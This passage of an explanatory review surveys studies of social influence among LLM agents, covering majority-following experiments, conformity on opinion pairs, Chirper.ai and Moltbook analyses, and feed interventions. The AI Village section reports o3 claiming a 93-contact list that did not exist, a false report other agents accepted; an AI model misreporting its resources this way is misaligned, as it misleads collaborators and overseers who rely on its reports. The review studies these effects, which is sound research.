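De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed both the reward and the memory. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. The researchers regularly swapped the options' names at random to cancel out any preference for a particular letter. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option followed this curve:

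P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's lead, from −1 if nobody supports it to 1 if everyone does, and β is the *majority force*, which measures how strongly agents tend to follow the majority. If 60% support an option (m = 0.2), an agent chooses it with probability 0.55 when β is 0.5, 0.60 when β is 1 and 0.77 when β is 3. A majority force of 1 is therefore similar to linear reinforcement, and above 1 small majorities tend to grow.

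Groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew. Agreement became very unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tendency was still strong enough for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. There is less evidence at this size, and the time that 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from one simulation.

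These experiments are strong evidence of influence because the options had no meaning and swapping their names removed most of the models' preferences. But they also made influence unusually easy, since the prompt contained little except other agents' choices. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents only watched a stream of simple choices and did not have to resist a wrong majority.

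Subjects on a forum have meaning, and models may already prefer some of them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this situation with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs". They added a term h for the model's own preference:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents had to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", starting with different levels of support for each. Groups that started evenly split always moved towards self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with nearly everyone supporting it and others with nearly everyone supporting self-identification. When 90% started with biological sex classification, virtually all runs kept that majority. When the choice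 was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups ended up supporting renewable energy from every starting point.

A large starting majority could keep a group in a position that the same model would otherwise abandon. If the researchers had started groups only from even splits, the identical outcomes would have looked like the result of shared disposition alone. By their equations, with β = 2, a majority of about 85% against the option agents favour can persist even if agents choose that option up to 74% of the time when opinions are evenly divided.

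More than 60% of the opinion pairs had this property for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30% for the ChatGPT model. When the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them, the group kept the new opinion. If topics behave the same way, an early flood of posts could affect a forum long after the flood ends. But agents on a forum can write about thousands of subjects, and they don't see a complete list of what everyone else has chosen.

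### Fifty agents with nothing to do

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents personas and memory stores but no task. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from identical starting conditions, for about 700 simulated hours in total.

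In all ten worlds, agents first contacted many others and later kept up regular contact with only a few partners. The number of pairs that recurred in at least five worlds was 2.7 times what chance would predict, even allowing for how many lasting partners each agent had. The choice of partner therefore depends partly on the agents themselves and not just on early luck. This result held only in the main set-up, not in several other combinations of models and personas.

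The main analysis covers partners, emotions and personality traits, so it does not show whether the ten worlds also settled on the same topics. Applying a topic model to the same transcripts could show whether they did.

Alisch and colleagues also exchanged memories between agents, much like the proposed swap of Juniper's notes. Across 20 pairs, the recipient's results on personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards those of the agent whose memory it received. Exchanging personas had almost as large an effect. All 20 pairs used the same strongly authoritarian agent as the donor, so milder memories may have less influence. Still, the result suggests that if Juniper's notes record what other agents said, they could change its later behaviour even after the original posts have left its feed.

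### The contact list that did not exist

While agents in the AI Village were organising an event, o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts, but no such list existed. The other agents agreed with it, and Tekofsky reports that the false belief spread to all of them and wasted more than eight hours. Influence between agents is by far the most likely cause, because shared training cannot easily explain why they all believed in the same invented list. However, the agents had a common goal and a good reason to rely on a colleague's contacts, and believing a false report about a task is different from developing an interest in a subject.

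A competition to play computer games is a closer parallel to topic choice. Agents announced in the group chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. When the organisers repeated the task without letting the agents share information, each agent stayed with the first game it had found.

Each agent persisted with its own game when it had no access to the chat. Access to the chat made agents more willing to switch, but also made their choices more alike. Social influence can therefore reduce fixation in individual agents while narrowing the range of choices across the population. The size of the effect is unknown, because Tekofsky does not report the number of repetitions and warns that events in the Village show only what can happen.

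### Similar agents are not always influenced agents

Suppose Juniper and another agent, Rowan, follow each other and both write about lighthouses. Rowan may have picked up the subject from Juniper. Or Rowan may have followed Juniper because both already wrote about lighthouses, which sociologists call *homophily*. Or they may never have affected each other, and write about lighthouses because they share a model or a prompt, or read the same news story.

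Comparing the agents' posts before and after they first made contact would help rule out homophily. Comparing them with agents that used the same model and read the same news but had no contact would help rule out common causes. The most reliable method is to hide Juniper's posts from a random half of the agents and see whether those agents write less about lighthouses than the rest.

### A year on Chirper.ai

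Chirper.ai is a social network where agents post, reply, search for trending posts and choose whom to follow. Each agent usually starts with a backstory in its prompt and keeps a memory of its actions. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed more than 7 million English posts and over a million interactions by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

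Hashemi and Macy found clear homophily. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow an agent that was already similar to them. Similarity between connected agents then grew about sixfold over a year, and it also grew among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Meanwhile, agents' posts moved away from their backstories. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence.

Measuring similarity over the length of a connection separates influence from initial similarity, but other explanations remain. If agents unfollow those that have become different from them, the remaining connected pairs will look increasingly similar on average, even if no pair has grown more alike. A platform-wide trend or a change to the underlying model could also make all agents more alike, whether or not they are connected. Tracking the same pairs throughout and comparing them with unconnected pairs of the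 same age would address both problems.

Information about an agent's neighbours also improved predictions of its opinions. A classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 80.1 to 83.3 for attitudes towards humans and from 64.2 to 69.2 for political leaning. But neighbours' opinions would help predict an agent's own even if agents had chosen like-minded neighbours and not influenced one another. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

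Some popular topics on Chirper.ai, including AI rights and the theory that the world is a simulation, had little connection to the agents' backstories. Yellowstone Park was another common subject, and posts often used the name in invented ways. It seems plausible that agents reinforced one another's interest in such an arbitrary topic, while their shared training could more easily explain AI rights. Starting a second Chirper.ai with the same agents would help test these explanations.

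### Little sign of influence on Moltbook

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* is by a different author. Their sample contained roughly 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments by nearly 39,000 authors, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. The data cover at most about the first three weeks of the site.

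Li and colleagues first compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts, using agents with at least ten posts. Most agents changed modestly and in different directions, and they were as likely to move away from the average Moltbook post as towards it. The most active agents changed least, which the researchers call inertia. Part of that difference comes from averaging, since an average of five posts varies more by chance than an average of 50.

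They then tested whether agents repeat what other agents reward. They divided each agent's history into blocks of ten posts, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and measured where the next block went:

net progress = (change in distance from low-scoring posts) − (change in distance from high-scoring posts)

Suppose Juniper's lighthouse posts did well and its recipe posts did badly. If its next ten posts are 0.10 closer to the lighthouse posts and 0.05 further from the recipe posts, its net progress is 0.05 − (−0.10) = 0.15. Across Moltbook, net progress values centred on zero and overlapped almost completely with the values from randomly shuffled scores.

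This is good evidence that votes didn't have a strong effect in those weeks, but it doesn't show that agents would ignore clear feedback. An agent that never looks up its scores can't respond to them, and the scores may have carried little information because the site tells agents to upvote generously.

In the third test, Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before each of its comments with the 20 it wrote afterwards, to see whether the later posts were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. They made the same comparison using random posts from the same day in place of the commented-on post. Again the changes centred on zero, and the two distributions largely overlapped.

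This design controls well for homophily, because an agent that already wrote about lighthouses before commenting on a lighthouse post would show no increase. The random posts help to control for news and other common causes. However, the influence of a single comment would be hard to detect in the next 20 posts. Agents also read many posts without commenting, and The Decoder cites an analysis by the security firm Zenity Labs that attributes much of the commenting to the automatic wake-up cycle. A small average effect could also be hard to see when two wide distributions overlap.

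Across the whole site, the average meaning of posts barely changed from day to day after the launch, but individual posts remained very different from one another and did not cluster more tightly over time. The most influential agents also changed from day to day. Under an urn model with strong reinforcement, concentration would instead have grown. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* likewise found no significant convergence in long-standing members' own language.

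### Can both sides be right?

The studies measured different outcomes under different conditions, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

| Study | Could agents choose similar company? | Control for common causes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | No, random pairs | Repeated runs and tests of single agents | Letters |
| De Marzo and colleagues, meaningless options | No, everyone saw everyone | Swapped names | Majority choice |
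| De Marzo and colleagues, opinions | No, everyone saw everyone | Different starting majorities | Majority choice |
| Alisch and colleagues | Yes | The same world repeated ten times | Lasting partners |
| Tekofsky | No, one shared chat | Game task repeated without sharing | False belief, choice of game |
| Hashemi and Macy | Yes, but they measured similarity from the start | Agents without backstories | Similarity of posts |
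| Li and colleagues | Yes, but they compared posts before and after | Random posts from the same day | Change in an agent's posts |

The experiments with assigned partners or a visible majority show that agents can influence one another. In most of them, the agent had to choose from a short list and saw little except others' choices. On Moltbook, agents don't have to pick subjects from a list, and another agent's post is a tiny part of an agent's context. Influence between the same models could therefore be strong in the experiments and almost undetectable on Moltbook.

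Repeated contact might also gradually change what an agent writes, even when a single comment does not. Agents on Chirper.ai could follow the same neighbours for a year, whereas the Moltbook study covered a few weeks of a new site. But the Chirper.ai study has weaker controls than the Moltbook study, so the rise in similarity it found is weaker evidence of influence.

An agent could also follow its partner within a conversation and return to its usual subjects afterwards. The echoing seen in pairs shows that a partner can affect an agent's replies within ten turns, while Li and colleagues looked at separate posts written later. Both results can be true if the effect disappears when the partner's text leaves the context and the agent has saved no notes about it.

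Shared models and prompts therefore seem a better explanation for the common subjects in Moltbook's early weeks than agents picking up topics from one another. An experiment could test this by starting ten copies of a forum with many posts about lighthouses and ten with many about recipes, then hiding other agents' new posts in half of each set. If the initial topic lasted only where agents could read one another's new posts, they would be reinforcing it. If all the forums drifted to machine consciousness, the agents' shared disposition would have more influence than the initial posts.

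### Changing the feed

If agents reinforce one another's topics, the order of posts in the feed could affect how strongly they do so. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* provides some evidence, although its purpose was to predict how people would react. The 2026 study showed 13,835 simulated users real posts from X over 20 time steps. The researchers added verified news, moved it up the feed or attached celebrity names to it. All three changes increased engagement with news, and moving it up the feed had the largest effect.

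The result suggests that position affects which posts agents respond to. Engagement here meant actions such as liking, reposting or commenting, so the result does not establish that agents would later write their own posts about news. In the urn model, a feed that gives the leading topic the best positions raises γ, while one that limits each topic's share of the top positions lowers it. With four lighthouse posts and one recipe post, lowering γ from 2 to 0.5 would cut the chance of another lighthouse post from 94% to 67%.

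Larooij and Törnberg's *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) tested six interventions in a simulation of political polarisation. This provides only indirect evidence about topics, because polarisation describes how far apart agents' positions are, not how many subjects they discuss. If a new feed led two camps that argue only about immigration to agree, polarisation would fall, but they might still talk about nothing else. A feed could also broaden their conversation to twenty subjects and leave them just as far apart on each. To find out whether an intervention reduces topic concentration, researchers would need to count the topics in agents' posts before and after it.
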